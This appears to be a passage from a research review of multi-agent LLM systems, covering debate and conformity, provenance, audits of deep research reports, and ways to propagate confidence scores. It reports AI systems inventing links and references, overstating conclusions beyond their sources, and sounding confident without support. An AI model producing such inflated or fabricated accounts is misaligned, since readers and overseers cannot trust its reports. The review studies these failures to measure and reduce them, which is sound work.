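Agreement between agents that are not independent is still some evidence that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that Kohli calculated for independent judges, but well above the 63.1% when at least one dissented.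 Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and many of the questions had divided those people, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. The result suggests that a synthesiser should give unanimity less weight than it would if the agents were independent, and should treat disagreement as a sign that the answer is less reliable.

Voting can also hide a correct answer that one agent has found. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model reached 90.5%, although a user without an answer key wouldn't have known which one to choose.

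### What happens when agents discuss their answers

In multi-agent debate, agents read each other's answers, often with reasons, and then revise their own. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that this can help because an agent with a correct reasoning step can show it to the others, who can check it. Early experiments by Yilun Du and colleagues found that debate improved factual accuracy and reasoning.

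Later work has been less favourable. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theoretical results from 2025 that seem to conflict, though both can be right because they start from different assumptions. One is a proof that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer. The other is that when similar agents exchange information equally, their belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate but doesn't improve on average. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the group that reached the second result also found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering separately when the answers were combined in the same way.

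Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how debate affects agreement. Seven models from seven companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. Among the 291 pieces with usable verdicts in every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented from about two-thirds of the group's wrong decisions, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

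Persuasion explains little of this rise in agreement. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in the full debate. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons brought this to 91.5%. When Shu showed them randomly generated verdicts, 89.5% of their changes were towards the displayed majority. So some of the new agreement came from imitation, but most of it appeared even when the judges saw no other verdicts.

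These figures describe the easier cases, because Shu had to drop any piece of code for which a judge gave an unreadable verdict, and this happened much more often when the judges were closely divided. Disagreement might last longer on the harder cases.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports how often a minority gave way in ordinary debates between copies of Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Test | Correct minority joined a wrong majority | Wrong minority joined a correct majority |
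|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| Science (ARC-C) | 22.5% | 74.5% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.7% | 79.3% |

Wrong minorities gave way more often than correct ones on every test, so debate can correct more answers than it spoils if the majority is usually right. But correct minorities also gave way in a quarter to a half of cases, and these are the cases where a dissenting agent is most valuable. The researchers then reduced this conformity by training the agents to choose which others to take into account. With this training, correct minorities gave way in 12.5% to 18.3% of cases, and accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 68.8% to 80.8%.

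Debate between agents can also slightly lower accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0% when copies of a 4-billion-parameter model debated. When the agents initially disagreed, the others' wrong reasoning swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases.

Stated confidence doesn't reliably protect a correct minority. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller when agents debated than when they revised their answers alone. In a debate on difficult arithmetic, one model reported an average confidence of 98.1% but got only 14.4% of its answers right. However, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that one pair of models made about 20% more corrections when they shared their confidence, although the raw confidence scores often didn't show which model was right.

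An agent may also change its answer without changing what it internally represents as true. *Silent Dissent* (2026) put agents among scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer, and examined each agent's internal state as it began its second answer. Agents that switched to the majority's answer still represented their original premise, though a transcript would show them as agreeing.

### What a synthesiser needs to know about each finding

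A synthesiser has to know where each finding originally came from before treating repeated findings as support for each other. Five web pages can rest on one press release, and several sections can draw on the same note, so counting citations or sections isn't enough. Agents also already tend to favour repeated evidence. The record should therefore trace each finding back to whoever measured, decided or witnessed the fact.

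It should also show whether each agent read the evidence itself or took the finding from another agent. If the agents exchanged answers, the synthesiser needs the answers they gave before the exchange. For the same reason, Shu recommends checking answers before any debate or second look. Replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test of the code corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate and in none afterwards, because hardly any votes were still close by then.

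A record of the messages between agents can also help predict errors. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a predictor to use both the messages an agent receives and its reply, which can show whether the agent adopted or corrected what it received. This improved AUROC for errors in the final answer by about 0.05 over an earlier method.

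Finally, the synthesiser needs to know which model produced each finding and how often those models err together on similar questions. Hossain and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted answers. The estimate helps the synthesiser judge how much weight to give agreement, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. On eight sets of factual claims, neither of their two methods for discounting shared errors was more precise than a simple majority vote.

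In the factory example, three of the five notes might come from articles based on the company's press release, and a fourth from an agent that had read one of the other notes. The fifth might cite the grid operator's connection schedule. The notes then have two origins, the company and the grid operator. If each is right 80% of the time about whether the factory will open before 2028, and their errors are independent, the odds that their shared answer is right are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the grid operator took its date from the company, all five notes have one origin, and the probability is back to 80%.

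## What audits of finished reports found

A reader of a finished report usually sees only the text and its citations, not the notes, handoffs and repeated sources behind it. Several research groups have audited finished reports by comparing their claims with the pages they cite. Some of these audits also score how confident the reports sound.

### How an audit works

An auditor splits the report into separate statements, downloads its sources and has a language model judge whether each source supports each statement. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, record the results in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the support grid, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ backs statement $i$, whether or not the statement cites it. Two of their measures combine the grids:

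$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}} \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum F_{ij}}$$

The worked example is an answer with seven statements and five sources. Four of its seven citations point to a source that backs the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid contains ten pairs in which a source backs a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10. The share of unsupported statements counts only the six statements that are relevant to the question. One of these has no support in any source, so the share is 1/6.

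Scoring tone doesn't require the sources. GPT-5 receives a separate prompt with examples of confident and hesitant phrases, then rates the whole answer from 1 (strongly not confident) to 5 (strongly confident).

Some pages can't be downloaded because they are behind a paywall or no longer exist. DeepTRACE couldn't download about 15% of links and excluded them from its audit. Under the checking prompt in *CompareDR*, a failed download also doesn't count as a contradiction. An audit that scored such claims as unsupported would make reports with many paywalled sources look worse than they are.

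### How well model judges agree with people

All the large audits use a language model as the judge because there are too many comparisons for people to make. The DeepTRACE audit needed about 80,000 judgements of support. To check the judge, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people rate the confidence of 100 answers and make 100 judgements of support. The judge's results correlated with theirs at 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for support. If the judge and the people each found support in half of the cases, a correlation of 0.62 would mean they agreed on about 81% of cases.

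For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, three experts scored 120 reports. The judge's support score for a report differed from the experts' average by 0.29 on a scale with a range of 2. This figure may overstate their agreement, because the researchers had revised the judge's prompts to match the experts' scores on the same reports. Separately, experts ranked three reports on each topic, and the judge produced exactly the same order 61% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from random ordering.

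Judges could also make mistakes that favour polished reports. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in synthesised reports, found that standard model judges are vulnerable to superficial cues. Audits are therefore better for detecting large differences between systems than for measuring one system's exact error rate.

### Tone and support in DeepTRACE

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table gives results for the five deep research modes and GPT-5 with ordinary web search. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns cover only the debate questions.

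| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |

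Reported citation accuracy for deep research ranges from 40% to 80%. The low end seems to be Gemini's score, which is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table.

An answer counts as one-sided unless it includes statements both for and against the position implied in the question. It counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and has a confidence score of 5. A one-sided answer that sounds very sure is therefore overconfident even if every statement in it is true, and a balanced answer never is, however certain it sounds.

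By this definition, fewer than 20% of deep research answers were overconfident. Ordinary AI search could be much worse. More than 90% of Perplexity's search answers were very confident and over 83% were one-sided, so at least 73% were overconfident if "very confident" means a score of 5. But GPT-5's rates of overconfidence in the two modes were almost the same, at 15.2% and 16.4%.

The two deep research modes with the fewest overconfident answers, Copilot and Perplexity, also had the most unsupported statements. In ordinary search, You.com and Perplexity left 23% to 47% of statements unsupported, well below the rates for their deep research modes. But six rows are too few to establish a relationship between overconfidence and support, and the tone scores cover only debate questions, while the support figures cover all questions.

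The most extreme figures also need caution. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements and about six citations. At 58% citation accuracy, three or four of those citations would be accurate. But only 22.5% of the statements were relevant, and if 97.5% of the relevant statements were unsupported, a typical report would contain less than one supported relevant statement. Most of the accurate citations would then have to be attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant.

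GPT-5's low rate may partly reflect its larger number of sources. A statement counts as supported if the judge finds support in any listed source, so each extra source is another chance for a mistaken match. GPT-5 averages 18 sources and Copilot about four. If the judge wrongly found support in a given source 5% of the time, an unsupported statement would pass in 60% of cases with 18 sources and 19% with four. Three of GPT-5's other scores are exactly 87.5%, which is 100% minus 12.5%. This may be a coincidence or a mistake in the table.

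### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

A citation can fail because the link is dead, because the page is about something else, or because a relevant page doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured these failures separately for 14 models on 130 research queries. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test for seven of the models.

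| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Checking that a report's links work reveals very little about whether the cited sources support its claims. Across the 11 commercial models in the study, the rank correlation between working links and factual support was about zero. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini did best on working links, but more than half of their citations failed the factual test. Relevance was a better guide to factual support, with a rank correlation of about 0.55.

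Onweller and colleagues use a strict test of support. A citation fails if the judge is uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to the uncited sentences before it, which may include the writer model's own comments. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but don't report how often it agreed with people.

They also varied the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches. The table shows how the percentage of citations with factual support changed.

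| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, an average of 42. At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant, so a report based on 150 calls would look as well sourced as one based on two. A suggested explanation is that the models become overloaded with information and mix up facts from different pages.

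That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent with only two searches may write a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier to support. The samples may also be small. The percentages could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 at two calls, and from fewer than 50 for Claude at each depth. The downward trend is consistent enough to take seriously, particularly for GPT-5.4, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

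Some links lead to pages that probably never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 23,269 links from ten systems' answers to the 100 expert-written tasks in DeepResearch Bench. It classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a record of it, and as invented if not.

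Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode invented 13.3% of its links, the highest rate, and another 5.2% were stale. OpenAI's deep research invented 3.5%, and another 6.6% were stale. The eight ordinary search systems invented between 3.0% and 8.8% of their links. Rao and colleagues report pooled rates of invented links of 10.7% for deep research and 4.8% for search, but 73% of the deep research links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the search systems, so the evidence points to a problem with Gemini more than with deep research in general.

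The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before the archive recorded it would count as invented, raising the rate.

They also tested newer models on 2,177 expert questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. A report covering several fields could therefore have many more dead links in one section than in another, even if both sections contain the same number of links.

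Dead links are fairly easy to remove. When three models could use a link checker while answering, fewer than 1% of their final links were confirmed dead. A report that has passed such a check looks more reliable, but a working link will pass even if the page doesn't support the claim.

### Whether better-rated reports are better supported

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* allows a rough check of whether polish is a sign of reliability, by comparing quality ratings with support for claims across four commercial systems. It used 100 reports from each system, collected in August and early September 2025. GPT-4o rated quality and clarity from 0 to 4 and judged how well each cited source supported its claim.

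| System | Overall quality | Clarity | Full support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.54 | 3.33 | 69% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 3.28 | 3.43 | 71% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 3.07 | 3.46 | 56% | 14% |
| Gemini | 2.93 | 3.50 | 55% | 9% |

The researchers don't report the last column, but it follows from their scores. On their scale from 1 for full support to −1 for none, the average score equals the share with full support minus the share with none. OpenAI's average was 0.49 and its share with full support was 0.71, so its share with none was 0.71 − 0.49, or 0.22.

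The two systems with the highest overall quality ratings also had the most fully supported claims, so ratings seem to track full support. But Gemini, which had the lowest quality rating, also had the smallest share of claims with no support, and OpenAI had the largest share. An average OpenAI report had 109 claim-source pairs, of which about 24 would have no support, compared with about seven of 78 in an average Gemini report.

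Clarity, which includes fluency and consistency of style, is closer to what readers experience as an assured tone. Ranking the four systems by clarity exactly reverses their ranking by overall quality, and the two clearest systems had the lowest shares of full support. But the best and worst clarity scores differ by only 0.17 points, and four systems are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

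*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) introduces FINDER, a more demanding version of DeepResearch Bench with longer instructions and 419 checklist items. A model rates each report's quality on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows instructions. A separate procedure measures citation accuracy, so by design the two scores don't overlap.

| System | Rated quality | Citation accuracy |
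|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 50.95 | 57.09% |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 46.25 | 65.98% |
| MiroFlow (English) | 42.20 | 22.73% |
| Perplexity deep research | 41.62 | 5.25% |
| AFM | 37.97 | 23.80% |
| MiroThinker | 33.51 | 41.60% |

The two systems rated highest for quality had the most accurate citations, but below them, higher-rated systems did not reliably have more accurate citations. Perplexity's reports scored well above MiroThinker's for quality, although Perplexity's citations were accurate only about an eighth as often. Across the ten configurations with both scores, the rank correlation between quality and citation accuracy is about 0.32. Gemini's first place in quality is also less impressive because the scoring compares every report with a reference report written by Gemini's deep research mode. The same mode had a top quality score on the original DeepResearch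 Bench, where it also invented the most links.

The FINDER team also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports from 2025. The most common of its 14 categories, at 18.95% of all failures, was content that sounded professional but had no factual basis, such as invented methods or references. This is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how much of each report was made up. Average agreement between the classifying model and human experts was high for two of the systems (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 and 0.85).

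Fabrication and insufficient searching tended to occur together. A section written from too little evidence may therefore confidently state invented claims where a careful human author would admit a gap. This fits the earlier conjecture that errors depend on how much a writer model has to write relative to its notes, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

### Conclusions that are stronger than their evidence

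A yes-or-no test of support can miss a claim that has some support but overstates the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for such claims, which they call smoothed. They extracted each report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and had one model search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for limits and counter-evidence. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They regard scores of 3 and above as materially misleading and 4 and above as severe.

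The table gives their results on 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Documents per report | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.8 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 9.8 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.6 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 17.4 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini deep research | 39.2 | 93% | 35% |

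Some of these conclusions used phrases such as "definitively proves". Others extended a result from one setting to all settings, or combined several techniques that researchers had tested only separately.

The percentages may be too high. A person who scored 73 of the claims gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had flagged. People also disagree with each other about such cases, with two human annotators giving exactly the same score 58% of the time.

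In the study, neither length nor the number of sources was a sign of a more careful report. Gemini wrote the longest reports from the most documents and overstated its conclusions most often. Among reports from the same system, though, the number of cited documents was almost unrelated to smoothing (a correlation of 0.03), and longer reports had slightly more of it (0.12).

One reason for the overstatement is that agents often don't open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and otherwise relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Such an extract would often omit a limitation described in the middle of an article.

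Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions that went well beyond their sources (a score of 3 or more) fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

A smaller human audit also found that overstatement was common. For *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that writes reports for venture capital investors, two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports. They judged 84.2% fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported, but 14 of the 20 reports still needed correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down overstated or partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported ones, three repaired citations, and six added important issues that the reports had left out, which checking only the existing claims would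 have missed.

The share of poorly supported claims in these audits ranges from under 10% to over 90%. *DeepFact* (2026) found 27.0% of claims unsupported in its set of deep research reports, and on DeepHalluBench's deliberately hard queries, 22% to 32% of claims were fabricated or misattributed. The audits covered different systems and questions, and they also judged claims by different standards. A claim that overstates a relevant source can count as partly supported in one audit and unsupported in another, so figures from different audits can't be combined into a typical error rate.

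### Whether tone predicts error

No published study appears to have tested whether a synthesised report's tone predicts how many false claims it contains, either across reports or across sections of the same report. The audits examined only closely related questions.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured the confidence of each answer to a debate question and its share of unsupported statements. They could use these data to check whether more confident answers had worse support, but they report only each measure's average for each system. That check would still assess support rather than truth, and one score for a whole answer can't show where its errors are. Singha Roy and colleagues compare wording with evidence claim by claim, but their score measures overstatement, so a strongly worded claim with weak evidence scores badly by definition. The score doesn't show whether a reader who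 saw only the wording could have identified that claim.

The evidence on short answers is more direct. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a method in which a model answers from a supplied text and separately states what it knows itself. When a Qwen model used phrases such as "I am confident" in this second statement, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of these statements contained no such phrase, and they were right 58.7% of the time, close to the overall figure of about 62%. Plain wording, which makes up most of a typical report, therefore gave a reader almost no indication of whether a statement was correct.

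Hedges can also appear in the wrong place. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how models describe earlier work on a research question. In one set of tests, models wrongly presented 138 papers as close matches for the question. In 58% to 90% of these errors, depending on the system, the model also acknowledged that the question was still open. These answers were suitably cautious overall but didn't hedge the false claim about the paper.

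A proper test on reports would need far more false claims than the five in the biographies that Meyer and colleagues audited. One judge would rate how certain each claim sounds without seeing the sources, and another would check the claim against independent evidence without seeing the first judge's rating. The researchers would then compare claims from the same system on similar topics, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the result.

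## Ways to make a report's stated confidence informative

Stated confidence can help readers find a report's errors only if it varies between claims. If every claim is marked 90%, readers can't tell which to check first. The confidence also has to stay with each claim through every handoff, and someone has to test it against whether the claims in the finished text are true, because rewriting can change a claim so that its old score no longer applies. For example, a researcher model may be right to put 90% on "the first line may open in late 2027 if the grid connection is ready", but that score doesn't apply to "the plant will open in 2027". No published system seems to do all of this yet, though several do part of it.

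### A report agent that scores its claims

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deep research agent that prints a confidence score after many of its claims. The agent breaks the report into questions because many of them have a correct answer to check against, while a whole report does not. A planner chooses the sections, a researcher writes search queries for each one, and a search model answers each query separately. A writer then completes the report.

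The search model alternates between thinking, searching and reading. At each step, a trained component uses the model's internal state to score how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion. Scores above 6 count as high confidence and scores below 4 as low.

In the paper's example, the model researches the principles of the investor Duan Yongping. Its score is 3 after the first search, rises to 8 when it opens one of the results, and ends at 7 for the finished answer. But the paper prints the opened page as a single sentence, which had already appeared in the search results. Unless the researchers shortened the page for publication, the score rose by five points without any new evidence.

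Yuan and colleagues tested calibration on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of questions that require long web searches. Their model had a normalised calibration error of 0.34, where lower is better, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best model, and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The 0.02 difference between the top two is small, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also reports no measure of discrimination, so it's unclear whether answers with high confidence scores were right more often than answers with low ones.

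The calibration test covers answers to questions, not claims in reports. The researchers scored the reports only on a quality benchmark, where their agent got 34.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode got 48.9. They didn't check whether the confidence scores printed in a report matched the truth of the claims beside them. They describe the confidence score as a measure of evidential support, not a direct estimate of the probability of being right. A false claim can have strong support, as Zhu and colleagues showed with planted documents.

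In the sample report, which covers three investors, the scores vary mainly between sections. The six scores in the section on Duan are between 6 and 8, the six in the section on Warren Buffett are between 3 and 5, and the eight in the section on Charlie Munger are all 3 or 4. This may reflect how much evidence the search found about each man. A reader could see from the scores that the Buffett and Munger sections need more careful checking, but would learn little about which sentences in them to doubt.

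The introduction has no scores, although it repeats claims about Duan's investments that are scored later. The writer composes the introduction and conclusion from the accumulated research, and the scores are evidently lost in the handoff. Hurried readers are also most likely to read these two parts.

The abstract says that the method "significantly increases user trust", but the paper reports no user study. Greater trust would be an improvement only if readers trusted the true claims more than the false ones.

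*DualStake* (2026) offers a way to check whether a confidence score follows the evidence. Its deep research agent states its confidence after each retrieval and again after the answer. The last retrieval score and the answer score are based on the same pages, so if confidence rises from 60% to 90% between them, the rise comes from writing the answer rather than from new evidence. Asking for the extra scores left the agent's performance about the same, so a developer could add this check without retraining the model.

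### Testing scores on finished reports

Radiology allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model's report with one that a radiologist wrote about the same images. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, to rate its confidence in its own chest X-ray reports from 0 to 10. The training used the same kind of reward as LoVeC but affected only the scores, so the model couldn't improve its calibration by writing safer reports.

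One version gives each sentence a confidence rating. The table shows the number of sentences at or above each confidence level and the share of those that the radiologist's report supported.

| Stated confidence | Untrained: sentences | Untrained: supported | Trained: sentences | Trained: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| 6 or more | 6,081 | 42.6% | 4,634 | 47.1% |
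| 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

The untrained model gave 99% of its sentences a score of at least 6, so its confidence barely varied. After training, about a quarter of the sentences scored below 6. The table implies that roughly 28% of these had support, half the rate for sentences scored 8 or more, which makes the scores useful for deciding which sentences to check. However, the AUROC rose only from 0.56 to 0.63, and the scores remained too high. Even among sentences scored 10, only 64% had support.

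Another version gives one score to the whole report. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.642 to 0.106, but a model that always stated 25% would have an even lower error, because average report quality was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise in the correlation between confidence and quality, from 0.14 to 0.43, is better evidence of progress.

When the researchers kept only the sentences with a score of 10, overall report quality fell from 0.262 to 0.097 because the filter also removed most of the correct findings. They recommend flagging doubtful sentences for a person to check instead of deleting them automatically.

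A radiologist's report can also omit a true finding, which would then count as unsupported if the model included it. Three clinicians therefore rated every sentence in 50 of the model's reports. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's confidence rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27 after. The improvement is modest, and the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

The same model wrote and rated these reports in one pass. In a pipeline, a later model would also need information about how doubtful its inputs were.

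### Carrying uncertainty along a chain

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate how the risk of error builds up as agents use each other's work. Each agent has a local uncertainty $u_v$, the estimated chance that it makes a mistake of its own. This can come from its token probabilities or from asking it. Each agent also reports how far it accepted every message it received, as an acceptance score $\alpha_{pv}$ between 0 and 1. If $r_p$ is the accumulated risk of an earlier output $p$, the risk of the new output $v$ is

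$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p)$$

The formula follows from assuming that an output is right only if the agent makes no mistakes of its own and inherits none from its inputs. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that these mistakes are independent.

One of the test questions says that four painters worked on a mansion for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and asks how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four, while another got it right. A summariser accepted the wrong answers with scores of 0.90 and the right one with only 0.30. The three agents' own risks were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, and the summariser's local uncertainty was 0.10, so

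$$r = 1 - 0.90 \times (1-0.18) \times (1-0.27) \times (1-0.015) \approx 0.469$$

The summariser gave the wrong answer, 47.25 hours. Its local uncertainty corresponds to 90% confidence, whereas the formula gives 53%. A final step can have high confidence because it combined its inputs properly, and still give a wrong answer because the inputs were wrong. The same could happen when a writer model turns a false note into a clear sentence.

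Liu and colleagues tested the method on four-agent systems with mathematics, medical and programming tasks. It improved AUROC for the final answer in most settings, with a median relative gain of 7.3%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to about 0.64. One of the largest gains was for Qwen3 8B on medical questions in a sequential chain, where AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.79. AUROC fell in a few settings.

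An agent's acceptance score was a good predictor of whether it would repeat an error. Agents repeated 5% of the wrong answers to which they gave the lowest acceptance scores and 97% of those to which they gave the highest. But when the researchers assumed full acceptance everywhere, AUROC fell by less than 0.02 in eight of nine comparisons, so the scores contributed little to the gains and most of the benefit came from counting earlier agents' uncertainty at all.

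The evaluation tested only how well the method ranked outputs, so there is no evidence that a risk of 0.469 means a 47% chance of error. The formula can never give an agent less risk than its local uncertainty, so risk tends to build up in long chains. If five agents in a row each have a local uncertainty of 0.10, and each after the first accepts the previous answer with a score of 0.9, the final risk is 0.34.

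A more serious problem for reports is that the formula treats supporting evidence as added risk. In the earlier example, a yes-or-no answer was 99.9% certain when five independent agents, each right 80% of the time, agreed on it. If a summariser accepted all five answers and made no mistake of its own, the formula would put its risk at $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The formula suits a calculation that needs every input to be correct, such as a growth rate based on two cost figures, but not a claim that would still have good support if one of its sources were wrong.

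Ganguly and colleagues allow an earlier message to lower risk as well as raise it. Their predictor reads the message and the reply, then estimates two effects on the receiving agent's risk: $\delta^{(0)}$ if the sender was right and $\delta^{(1)}$ if the sender was wrong. It weights these by the sender's estimated risk and adds them to a local score $b_v$:

$$\hat r_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_p \bigl[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv} + \hat r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

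where $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Suppose an agent's local score is −2, which corresponds to a risk of 12%, and the sender has a 30% risk of being wrong. If the agent appears to have copied the message, the effects might be −0.5 for a correct sender and +2 for a wrong one, which raises its risk to 15%. If it appears to have checked and corrected the message, the effect for a wrong sender might be −1 instead, and its risk falls to 7%.

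Carrying risk through several steps accounts for part of the method's advantage. In sequential chains, average AUROC was 0.655 when the predictor used each sender's accumulated risk and 0.631 when it used only local risk. The simpler formula from Liu and colleagues still did better in four of six sequential comparisons with Qwen3 4B, the largest model in this test. It also needs no training and can produce a score as soon as an agent replies. Ganguly and colleagues' predictor needs training examples in which someone has marked each agent's answer right or wrong, and it can score an exchange only after the reply.

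Both methods assign one risk value to each message, and each team tested its method mostly on tasks where each agent's answer is either right or wrong. But a section draft may contain twenty claims, each with different sources. To apply either method to a report, a system would first have to record which earlier claims each new claim depends on.

### Recording what a score means

Xia and colleagues survey alternatives to passing on a single probability. An agent can instead pass on a range such as 50–80%, a list of assumptions it hasn't verified, or a graph that ties each score to a particular claim. The system can also use uncertainty to decide whether to search again, switch to a stronger model or ask a person for help. This is often more useful than handing a doubtful claim to the next agent with a warning.

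Richer forms of uncertainty preserve more information but are harder for the next component to use. A writer model can easily copy "75%" into a sentence, but it is less obvious what it should do with a graph of 40 claims. If it extracts only the numbers, it loses the links between claims that gave them meaning. Latent uncertainty, which stays in a model's internal state, is an extreme case of this problem.

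A score's meaning can also change while its value stays the same. Suppose the search step for the battery factory gives a score of 90% because it found plenty of relevant pages. If the writer prints that number beside the opening date, a reader will take it as the chance that the date is right. Xia and colleagues call this object drift. A score can also be reused for a decision it isn't reliable enough to support. For example, a score that roughly ranks claims for checking may be far too unreliable for deciding which claims to include in the report.

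The survey proposes keeping a description with the score that covers what the score is about, what it is for, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who will act on it. For the factory, the description might explain that 75% is the researcher model's estimate of the probability that the first line will open before 2028, meant for readers of the report. This seems sensible, but the survey offers it as a way of analysing systems and doesn't test whether it reduces errors. The survey also finds much less research on how people and organisations use uncertainty than on how models calculate it.

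### Judging the wording by what readers predict

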